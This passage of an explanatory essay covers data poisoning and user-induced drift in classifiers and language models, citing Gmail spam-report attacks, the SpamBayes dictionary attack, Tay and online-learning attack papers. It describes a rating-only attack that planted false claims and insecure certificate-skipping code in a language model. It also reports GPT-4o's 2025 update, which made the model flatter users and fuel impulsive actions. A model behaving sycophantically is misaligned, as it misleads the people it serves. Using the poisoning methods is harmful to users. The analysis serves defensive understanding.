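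Finally, suppose several hundred birders object to the splitting of a species and agree to keep using the old name for their own photographs. Each of them has one account, believes the name is right and follows the app's rules. But they are acting together to make the model behave in a way its operator doesn't want, which is data poisoning if poisoning is defined by purpose. NIST's wording is harder to apply, because no single person controls much of the data and its taxonomy doesn't specify whether a crowd can be an adversary. Whether the birders are poisoning the app also depends partly on what its operator has asked users to do. If the operator had invited users to settle names by vote, the same labels would be ordinary participation.

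### How much well-meaning teachers vary

The robot study gives some idea of how much people disagree without an attack. The 40 students could type any name for each of the 25 objects, and no object got the same name from all of them. The number of different names ranged from three, for a plastic apple, to 14, for a red cup. For the apple, 90% of the students chose the most common name, compared with 25% for the red cup. If all 40 had taught one shared classifier, its best possible answer for the red cup would have matched the name that ten of them used.

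Much of this variation is in how detailed the names were, not in what students believed the objects to be. One student wrote "Honey" where another wrote "Almost Empty Yellow Honey Jar", just as one birder might write "duck" and another "mallard". A fixed list of names would remove most of it. But ten students gave the same name to at least two different objects, such as "Cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug, and seven gave more than one name to the same object. Some names didn't fit the object at all. One student called the glue "Insert Stick Joke Here", and another called the stapler "The Better Robot".

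Students who had programmed robots before showed the robot about six images per object, compared with about four for the rest, but their robots were no more accurate. Eighteen of the 40 students retaught an object in the same session after the robot got it wrong. Only six went back to objects from earlier sessions, according to the paper's results section, although its discussion puts the figure at 45%. Students therefore supplied extra labels mostly where they had just seen a mistake. An operator who trains a classifier on users' corrections would get a similarly uneven sample, with few labels for errors that nobody notices.

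The robot's accuracy varied a lot from student to student, and Ayub and colleagues suggest that the different ways students named objects affected it. They didn't test this separately, and the number or quality of the images could also explain the variation. The participants were all students aged 18 to 37 working in a laboratory, so the study probably understates how much the public would vary.

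One student labelled a bowl "Plate". That might have been a joke, a slip or a sincere opinion about a shallow bowl, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

### Why no update rule can be right in both cases

A single odd label hardly matters, but the same difficulty arises when thousands of labels change together. It leads to an argument with three premises:

1. The learner receives only inputs and labels.
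2. A real change of meaning and a false campaign can produce the same inputs and labels, in the same order.
3. The right output differs between the two cases.

So no update rule gives the right output in both cases. An update rule turns a starting model and a stream of examples into a new model, and the same start and stream give the same new model. Suppose users have begun to call some species by a new name. The updated model is wrong in the case of the campaign if it uses the new name, and wrong in the case of the real change if it keeps the old one. The argument in this form doesn't come from any one paper, but it is short enough to check directly.

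A rule that chooses randomly has the same problem. If it adopts the new name with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after a real change and with probability $q$ after a campaign. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make a closely related argument in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, where a learner receives a batch of data of which only a fraction $\alpha$ is real. If $\alpha$ is one half, the false half could be an exact copy of the real half with its average shifted, and no method could determine which half is right. They therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. For the renamed species, the list would contain the old name and the new one. The number of verified examples then needed to choose from a list of $m$ answers grows only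 with the logarithm of $m$. They assume a fixed truth and a single batch, whereas the argument above lets the truth change over time.

Operators can pair a classifier with a drift detector, a program that compares new examples with old ones. When the two differ enough, the detector signals the operator's system to replace the classifier with one trained on recent examples. Korycki and Krawczyk, who study changing data streams, argue that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from adversarial drift, because they measure how much the data have changed without analysing the new examples. The most serious attack they describe uses false examples that form a coherent pattern, so methods for finding outliers miss them. A detector would then make the attack more effective, because it would cause the system to train the new classifier on the false examples.

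They also propose their own detector and report that it withstands such attacks well. This doesn't refute the argument, because they assume that real drift becomes increasingly present as the stream goes on, while attacks tend to come and go and usually make up only a small portion of the stream. An operator who can rely on that assumption has ruled out the case in premise 2.

Two other results concern fixed datasets. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers classifiers that make one decision for each group of similar examples. If $n$ examples come from $k$ groups, some attack with at most $n/k$ false examples is more likely than not to change what every such classifier learns. For a million photographs of 10,000 species, the attack needs at most 100 false photographs. NIST also cites a finding that backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker trains into a model, can't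 be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

### Ways out of the argument

The first premise is the easiest to reject, because an operator knows more than the update rule uses. The operator can check the published revisions to the Clements checklist to see whether a species has really split. It may also know where each photograph came from and how old each account is, or have some labels from people it trusts. Such information helps only if it differs between the two cases and the campaigners can't fake it. They could recruit people with old accounts, but they couldn't edit the checklist. The argument therefore rules out only methods that rely on the stream alone.

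The second premise is true in principle, but a campaign, unlike a real change, takes continued effort to sustain. If honest users send 10,000 ducks a month, the campaigners must send more than 30,000 cats a month to stay above the prototype app's threshold of three quarters, for as long as they want the error to last.

Waiting therefore helps the operator tell a real change from a campaign. Suppose the two seem equally likely at first, a campaign has a 20% chance of giving up each week, and a real change never reverses. If the new labels are still arriving after ten weeks, the odds are about nine to one that the change is real. But if it is, the app will have used an outdated name for those ten weeks. Waiting also works badly for rare birds, where seven photographs a week may be enough to keep a campaign going. It doesn't help with honest mistakes at all, because people can go on mistaking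 coots for ducks with no effort.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the operator means by the right name. If the right name is whatever most users currently call the bird, a successful campaign makes its own name right, much as slang becomes standard English. The right output is then the same in both cases, so the third premise is false. If an authority such as the Clements checklist decides the right name, the third premise holds but the first does not, because the operator can consult the authority to find out which case it is in.

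An agreed taxonomy lists the categories but doesn't determine which photographs belong in each one, so the thousand people would keep labelling coots as ducks whichever checklist they used.

### Stable and moving problems

The argument matters most when both cases are plausible, which depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Cats, for example, will look much the same for centuries, so developers can label pictures of them once and keep using those labels. If users suddenly start labelling cats as ducks, the operator doesn't have to consider a change in cats as a possible explanation.

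Senders rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so this year's spam may look nothing like last year's. What people regard as spam changes too. Someone may sign up for a newsletter, lose interest and report it as spam a year later. If hundreds of people report the same newsletter in one week, they could plausibly be bored subscribers or friends of a competitor, and there is no checklist for telling which.

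Whether a problem is stable or moving also affects how to test the model. If a model starts to get old test examples wrong on a stable problem, it has probably got worse. On a moving problem, it may have correctly followed a change, so an operator who insisted on perfect scores for old examples would prevent it from learning what users now want.

The bird app has some of both. Each species' appearance is stable, although new cameras can change the pictures. The names of species and the places where they live change occasionally. The operator can treat these separately. When a checklist merges two species, the operator only has to edit the list of names, without retraining. When a checklist splits a species into two that live in different places, the app can often choose between them by location. Spam is harder to separate this way because both the messages and people's opinions of them keep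 changing, and spammers can open accounts and report their own messages as "not spam".

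## Evidence from spam filters, chatbots and laboratory data streams

Gmail's users can report a message as "not spam" if the filter has caught it by mistake, and spammers have tried to use these reports to retrain the filter. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter will let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

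The spammers use the button that every user has, and Gmail's filter is working as designed when it treats their reports as evidence. They need many accounts, since a few people can send only a limited number of reports, but Bursztein notes that underground forums routinely sell accounts and internet addresses.

He doesn't say whether any of the four attempts succeeded, and the count leaves out any attack that Google failed to notice. Even if the spammers shifted one classifier, this may not have put much more spam in people's inboxes, because Gmail combines several classifiers with other signals, such as the sender's reputation. His account is therefore good evidence that people attack feedback buttons, but it provides little evidence of how well the attacks work.

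People also use feedback to get good content treated as bad. In Bursztein's example from 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. He advises developers to assume that someone will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

### Poisoning a spam filter with real spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured the damage from a laboratory attack on another spam filter, SpamBayes, which is free and had over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the email its staff receive. They also assumed that the attacker can only send email and can't alter the filter or its labels.

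SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email) and 1 (typical of spam). Suppose the training set has $S$ spam messages, of which $s$ contain the word, and $H$ legitimate messages, of which $h$ contain it. The raw score is

$$\frac{s/S}{s/S + h/H}$$

The filter has little data on rare words, so it moves their scores towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores of a message's most informative words into one score and labels the message as spam, unsure or legitimate.

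In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, but when it next retrains the filter, every ordinary word in them becomes slightly stronger evidence of spam.

A small number of messages can have a large effect because most words appear in few emails. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its raw score is 0.05. After 101 attack messages, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.51. The score of a rarer word, found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, would rise from 0 to 0.91. As with the cats in the bird app, the attacker's share of all the examples matters less than their share of the examples that affect a particular answer.

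Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly from the archives of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages and added 101 attack messages, 1% of the total. When the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. An attack with a 98,568-word English dictionary did less harm, because a dictionary leaves out the slang and misspellings found in real emails.

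The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original email, so at 1% the attacker had still written about three quarters of the text in the training set. An organisation that ignored extremely long messages when retraining would have stopped this version of the attack.

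A second attack is harder to spot because it needs fewer words. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 12 of the 20 targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

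SpamBayes was a real filter, and retraining on incoming mail was an ordinary way to use it. But the attack was an experiment, and the paper doesn't report that anyone had used it against a real organisation. The paper also assumes that nobody looks through the training data and removes the attack messages.

The dictionary attack experiment shows that correct labels aren't always enough. All of the attacker's messages had the right label, and they still made the filter worse. Having experts label every photograph in the bird app might therefore not solve the problem.

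### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of users changing an AI system, and one of the hardest to interpret. Microsoft released Tay, which imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account.

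Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for that attack. The Next Web (2016) noted at the time that Microsoft didn't explain what the vulnerability was. Microsoft also didn't say outright that Tay had learned to be offensive. It came closest in a general remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

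The vulnerability may have been Tay's "repeat after me" command, which made it post whatever the user wrote next. Many of its offensive tweets came about this way. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention the command, so it doesn't show whether the developers built it in or Tay learned it.

A tweet produced by this command is not evidence of learning, because a frozen program with the same command would repeat the same words without changing its answers to later users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning.

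Repetition probably doesn't account for all of Tay's offensive replies. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive conversations itself. One widely shared reply connected the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler and atheism, and the surviving thread shows no command to repeat anything. But that doesn't prove that users taught Tay the reply, because Tay might have assembled it from text it held before its release.

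Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay was designed to incorporate users' text into its replies and tweets. But he thought "learning" was hardly the word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. If he was right, Tay could still have undergone user-induced drift, because it could have stored one user's insult and used it in a reply to another, even if no parameter changed. But Hammond wasn't writing as one of Tay's developers, and he didn't trace any particular tweet to an earlier user.

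To establish that Tay drifted, someone would have to ask it the same neutral questions before and after the attack, from an account that took no part in it, and find out which users' messages caused any difference. Microsoft's statement contains neither kind of evidence. Hammond said he hoped that Tay would come back and explain the source of each of its tweets. Those explanations would have settled much of the dispute.

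Tay is better evidence about the limits of testing, whether it learned from Twitter users or merely repeated them. Microsoft says it had added a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot. It also had experience with its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which already had about 40 million users. None of this prepared Microsoft for what a hostile crowd on Twitter would try.

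### Attacks on a stream of examples

In laboratory experiments, researchers can show that an attack changed a learner by comparing the same learner with and without the attack. But they have usually given the attacker far more power than any user has.

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished two goals that an attacker might have. In the fully online setting, people use the classifier while it learns, so the attacker wants every version to be wrong. In the semi-online setting, the learner goes through the stream one example at a time, but people only use the version that comes out at the end. If $f(w_t)$ is the error rate of version $t$ and the stream has $T$ examples, the attacker tries to maximise

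$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t) \quad \text{(fully online)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(w_T) \quad \text{(semi-online)}$$

while changing no more than a fixed number of examples.

The bird app in its original form is fully online. It would be semi-online if the operator trained a copy on each month's photographs in the order they arrived and released the copy at the end of the month.

The best time to attack depends on the setting. With a constant step size of 0.01, a mislabelled cat loses 1% of its remaining effect with each later photograph, so after 100 photographs only 37% of its effect is left. A prankster who cares only about the end-of-month release therefore does best to wait until the last few days, while one who wants strangers to see wrong answers all month does best to start early. The computed attacks followed this pattern. In the semi-online setting, they changed mostly late examples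 when the step size was constant or shrank slowly. In the fully online setting, they changed mostly early examples, or on some image datasets spread the changes out.

The learner was the simple two-class classifier described earlier, and its tasks included telling handwritten 1s from 7s, sandals from boots, and spam from other email. Without an attack, it was more than 90% accurate on every task. The attacker knew the algorithm, any defences and every example in the stream, including those that hadn't arrived yet. The attacker could also replace some of the examples with anything inside a fixed range.

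The attacks were highly effective on the image and spam tasks, and Wang and Chaudhuri concluded that the semi-online setting may be the easier one to attack. They suggest that the final version depends heavily on a small number of examples, which the attacker can concentrate on. Monthly retraining therefore doesn't protect an operator who fails to check the new version, because the attacker can plan around the retraining date.

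They also tried flipping the labels of some examples at the start of the stream, at the end or at random places. This is closer to what a user of the bird app can do, but even the most effective of the three placements did less damage than the best computed attack.

The computed attacks never needed to change a label. In this kind of classifier, the update depends only on the product of the label (+1 or −1) and the list of numbers that describes the input. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so an attacker who can choose the input freely gains nothing from choosing the label too. Users can't choose inputs as freely, because the numbers with their signs reversed may not correspond to any photograph someone could take.

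### An attacker who can't see the future

No real attacker knows what other users will upload tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues removed this knowledge and found that the attacker hardly missed it.

They treated poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle in changing wind. At each step, the attacker can alter the new example before the learner receives it, and pays a cost of

$$g = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}} + g_{\text{per}}$$

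where $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker altered the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to keep the total cost low over the whole stream, with later costs counting for less. To do this, the attacker simulates a plausible future from the examples seen so far, plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first one and then plans again.

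In one test, the learner estimated the centres of two groups of unlabelled points, which lay around −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker tried to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 examples, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 if it did nothing, 1,265 if it planned without knowing future examples, and 1,256 if it knew the whole stream in advance. Knowing the stream in advance therefore accounted for less than 1% of the reduction from 3,643 to 1,256.

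Planning ahead helped the attacker much more. An attacker who minimised only the immediate cost at each step reached 3,372, hardly better than doing nothing. The attacker who planned ahead made large changes early to move the model quickly, and then needed only small ones to keep it in place. An operator watching for strange examples would therefore have had the best chance of noticing the attack near its start.

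Zhang and colleagues ran ten more tests on real datasets, with 300 examples in each. In seven of them, the attacker could plan 80 steps ahead and did as well as the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, they limited planning to 20 steps to keep each attack under 24 hours of computing time, and the attacker did worse.

They also trained an attack program by trial and error, a method that doesn't require the formula for the learner's update rule. The program came close to the best possible result in most tests. It still saw the learner's parameters at every step and could alter every example, including other people's. The experiment shows that attackers with both powers don't need to know future examples, but it doesn't show what attackers can do without those powers.

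### Where accuracy collapses

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who changes labels instead of inputs, and found a threshold beyond which a classifier's accuracy suddenly collapses. They used a method from theoretical physics in which a "teacher" model supplies the right answers and a "student" model learns from them. The attacker sits between the two and mixes each right answer $y$ with a wrong one $y^*$:

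$$y^{\dagger} = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*$$

The student receives the right answer when $a = 0$ and the attacker's answer when $a = 1$. A larger $a$ brings the attacker a larger penalty, at a rate set by a number $C$. The attacker chooses $a$ to balance this penalty against the benefit of misleading the student more.

For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best choice in the long run is $a = 1/(C+1)$, and the student ends up the same fraction of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, so that every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat. If the student has gone a fraction $d$ of the way, its output is

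$$(1-d)\,y + d\,(-y) = (1-2d)\,y$$

The sign of the output determines the student's answer. While $d$ is below one half, the sign is right and the student agrees with the teacher on every input. Since $d = 1/(C+1)$, $d$ passes one half when $C$ falls below 1. The sign is then wrong on every input, and accuracy drops from 100% to zero.

The parameters themselves don't jump. At $C = 1.1$, $d$ is about 0.48, so the student's outputs have shrunk to about 5% of their original size, but its accuracy is still perfect. By also tracking the size of the outputs, an operator would get plenty of warning of a collapse that accuracy alone wouldn't reveal until it happened.

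Moving every label halfway to its opposite has the same average effect on a linear student as flipping half of the labels at random. The collapse comes at this threshold because, beyond it, wrong labels outnumber right ones.

Small batches help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues worked out how far a simple step-by-step attack moves the average student when it learns from $P$ examples at a time and the attacker uses the same $a$ for the whole batch:

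$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

With $C = 1$, the student moves 75% of the way to the attacker's target if it learns from one example at a time, 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. Larger batches weaken the attack because the same $a$ applies to the whole batch and can't be tailored to each example.

Collecting corrections into batches before updating would probably not give the bird app this protection on its own, because people who label their own photographs choose each label separately. If the attacker can choose a different $a$ for each example, $d$ is $1/(C/3+1)$ for every batch size, including a single example.

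Having access to only part of the data weakens the attacker much more. If the attacker can alter a fraction $\rho$ (rho) of the labels in a very large batch, the cost effectively rises from $C$ to $C/\rho$. With $C = 1$ and access to a tenth of the labels, the student moves only 9% of the way instead of 50%. Under the formula, the attacker can compensate by using labels beyond $y^*$. An attacker who can only flip labels between "cat" and "dog" can't do that, and would need to flip more than half of them to cross the threshold, however low the cost of each flip.

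Margiotta and colleagues then attacked neural networks. Some learned to tell 1s from 7s. Others were pretrained on a large collection of photographs and updated only their last layer to tell cats from dogs. Accuracy collapsed in every experiment, although more gradually with small batches. The attacks ran for 100,000 batches per stream in most of the tests, and the learners had no defences.

Margiotta and colleagues' step-by-step attacker, which looks only one step ahead, did almost as well as one that knew the future, whereas the impatient attacker in Zhang and colleagues' tests failed. The difference is probably how much weight each attacker gave to the next version of the model. Margiotta and colleagues let their attacker give extra weight to damage at the next step, and tuned that weight in advance. For the step size in their linear simulations, their formula gives a weight of 50.

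### Learning from inputs without labels

In Zhang and colleagues' test with two groups of points, the attacker moved the learner without supplying any labels, because the learner used none. Some classifiers that learned from labels before release can be influenced in the same way. In test-time adaptation, a released classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it is classifying. Developers use it when conditions change, such as when a new camera makes every picture darker.

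One common method is to subtract the average of each batch. Suppose the bird app classifies 100 photographs at a time. It is designed for batches that are nearly all ducks, which have values around 0, and it labels anything above 5 "not a bird". If a new camera raises every photograph's value by 2, the batch average rises to about 2. The app subtracts that average from each value, which brings the ducks back to around 0.

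Suppose that a batch holds 69 ducks, one cat at 8 and 30 photographs of garden chairs at 10. The average is 3.08, so the app treats the cat as if it were at 4.92 and calls it a duck. If one of the chairs had been a duck instead, the app would have labelled the cat correctly. The people who photographed the chairs typed nothing and gave no false information, and the app still labels the chairs correctly. Only the person with the cat gets a wrong answer. A frozen classifier would have labelled the cat correctly, because it judges each photograph separately.

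If the app computes a new average for every batch, the error disappears once the batches no longer contain chairs. The error lasts longer if the app keeps a running average or changes its parameters. Some test-time adaptation methods adjust the parameters to make the classifier more confident in its own predictions, so it could treat the cat at 4.92 as another example of a duck.

The danger depends on what the attacker can see and control. Thirty photographs of chairs are enough if they all land in the same batch as the cat. But if the app receives 10,000 photographs an hour and sorts them into batches at random, those thirty make up 0.3% of the photographs and move the average of a typical batch by only 0.03. To match the effect of thirty chairs in one batch, the pranksters would need to supply about 3,000 of the 10,000 photographs. An attacker who can choose which photographs share a batch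 is therefore far more powerful than one who can only upload, even if both know exactly how the app works.

### The missing field measurements

The experiments on streams differ from the bird app mainly in what the attacker knows and can alter.

| Experiment | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, dictionary attack | The language of the victim's email | The text of messages the attacker sends |
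| Wang and Chaudhuri | The algorithm, any defences and the whole stream, including future examples | A limited number of examples from anyone |
| Zhang and colleagues | The current model and the examples so far, and usually the update rule | The input of every example, at a cost |
| Margiotta and colleagues, step-by-step attack | The update rule, the current model, the right answers and past inputs | The labels of all examples or of a share of them, at a cost |

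A user of the bird app sees the names it suggests and can alter only their own photographs and labels. The dictionary attack, the oldest of the four, comes closest to that position. The later papers assume a more powerful attacker, partly because Kloft and Laskov, and later Wang and Chaudhuri, argue that a defence shouldn't rely on secrecy. This is sensible for an operator who wants to prepare for the worst, but the results don't predict what ordinary users will do.

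Field cases could fill the gap, but few are public, and those above lack essential data. Google counted the attacks on Gmail's filter but published no measure of the damage. Tay's posts were public, but outsiders could not tell how much of their content it had learned. A convincing case would need the corrections that users sent, the model before and after them, and both versions' answers to the same inputs. Ideally, the operator would also train a third version without the suspicious corrections, to check that they caused the change. Only the operator has all of this, and publishing it would embarrass the company and help the next attacker, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that such changes are rare.

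Changes caused by honest mistakes are even less likely to appear in the record. An operator may notice a flood of reports from spammers in one week, but a thousand people who mistake coots for ducks over several years leave no such pattern and have no reason to tell the operator. Users who do notice a problem, such as the iNaturalist contributor who described misidentifications feeding back into the suggestions, usually can't see the training data. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is one of the better documented cases, although GPT-4o is a language model rather than a classifier. The company withdrew the update within days and then explained it in public.

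## Language models trained on their users' feedback

A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so users can't correct it by picking the right category from a list. Operators usually ask them for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole answer instead. The rating doesn't change the model the user is talking to, but it can help train a later version, which makes this a form of periodic retraining. The operator learns from a thumbs-down that something was wrong but not what, and a thumbs-up is even less specific.

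### From a rating to a change in parameters

When a user rates a model's response, the operator logs the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and the rating $f$, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Later, in a step called preference tuning, a training program adjusts a copy of the model to make liked responses more probable and disliked ones less probable.

A method known as KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) works with single ratings like these. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used it to test whether an attacker could change a model through ratings alone. KTO compares the model with a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before the tuning began:

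$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. If tuning has made the response more probable, $r_\theta$ is positive. The loss for one rated response is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big)$$

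The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The term $z_0$ measures how far, overall, the model's responses to that prompt have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change affects the loss. Hillel and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

Before tuning, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero, so the loss is 0.5 for every rated response. If $z_0$ stays close to zero, doubling the probability of a liked response lowers the loss to about 0.483, and making the response ten times as probable lowers it to 0.443. For a disliked response the sign is reversed, so the loss falls when the response becomes less probable.

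The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training on a thumbs-up raises the probability of every token in the response. If a user likes a recipe that contains a wrong cooking time, their thumbs-up also makes the model more likely to repeat that error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt instead of single ratings. Its loss falls as $r_\theta$ for the preferred response increases relative to $r_\theta$ for the rejected one.

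Some companies first train a separate reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model can score millions of responses that nobody has rated, so an error in it can do much more harm than one bad rating.

### Planting a claim with ratings alone

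Someone who rates a language model's answers can only reward what the model produces, whereas a prankster in the bird app can type any label, such as "duck" under a picture of a cat. If the model rarely claims that some invented animal exists, an attacker who wants to teach it that claim has few answers to reward.

Hillel and colleagues got around this by having the attacker give the model two sentences, one true and one false, and ask it to pick one at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model picks the false sentence and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. In a second version, the attacker also includes the question that later users are likely to ask, so that training links the false sentence to that question.

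The random choice makes the ratings more effective. Let $p$ be the probability of the false sentence. A thumbs-up for that sentence moves the model by an amount roughly proportional to $1-p$, since a sentence that already comes out every time can't become more probable. The attacker can give that thumbs-up in a fraction $p$ of attempts, so the average progress per attempt is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it is about 25 times as large as when $p$ is 1%.

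Real models produced the false sentence fairly close to half the time. The rate was 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% for Zephyr-7B-beta and 43% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

Their main experiments trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on simulated logs rather than logs collected from users. Of the 2,000 rated examples, 200 came from the attack and the rest from a public dataset of rated responses. They then tested the model with two-choice questions about an invented animal that didn't ask it to choose at random. The model picked the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterward, or 65% if the attacker had added the likely question. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%.

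Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the simpler attack may only have removed the model's preference for the truth, while the 65% result suggests that the model had come to prefer the false claim. An attacker who could write the responses directly would have done better. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers straight into the training data, the model chose them 97% of the time.

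False financial news, such as a report that a stock index had fallen 9% in a day, was easier to plant. The model chose it 34% of the time even before poisoning, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models tending to make things up when a financial question is vague. The figure rose to 81% with 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, and was still 73% with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones.

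They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the total. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the parameters the same way, while the clean ones mostly push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect. This fits the prank cats example, where only the share of examples near the input mattered. Here, few of the clean ratings probably concerned the day's stock prices, so few were near the poisoned examples.

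Although 200 poisoned ratings were enough to win most two-way choices, free-text answers changed much less. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, but the model went back to its original answers when asked open questions about the animal or the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers.

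The two measures differ because a two-choice question compares a false sentence with only one alternative, while in free text the model could write many other things instead. Most chatbot users ask open questions, so the free-text results are the better guide to what they would see.

Computer code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that don't check a website's security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model wrote the unsafe version in 60% of its free-text solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If they are right, the attack is better suited to promoting bad practices than to spreading false information.

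The effect was also far smaller under DPO. The paper reports 11% for two-choice questions about the animal and 5% for free text. It is unclear from the wording whether 11% is the new rate or the increase from the old one, but either is far below 51%. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, which seems to overstate their similarity. The result does show that the weakness isn't limited to KTO.

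The researchers tested no commercial system, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. A company with hundreds of millions of users trains on only some of their ratings, so a hundred ratings from one account might never reach the training set. The experiments also don't show whether a planted claim would survive the next round of tuning on honest ratings.

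### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can change a language model without attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

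An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.14 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the frank answer loses by 0.02 points. Training then favours flattery, even though the users' ratings have not changed.

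Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

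The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the ratings were worth following. The operator of the bird app would make a similar mistake by checking the app's answers about coots against labels from users who had accepted its suggestions.

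OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

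This case is stronger evidence of user-induced drift than Tay, because OpenAI itself identified the training signal. But it doesn't show how much of the change came from users. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company doesn't report training a version without the new signal to separate these causes.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

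### What users praise and what they correct

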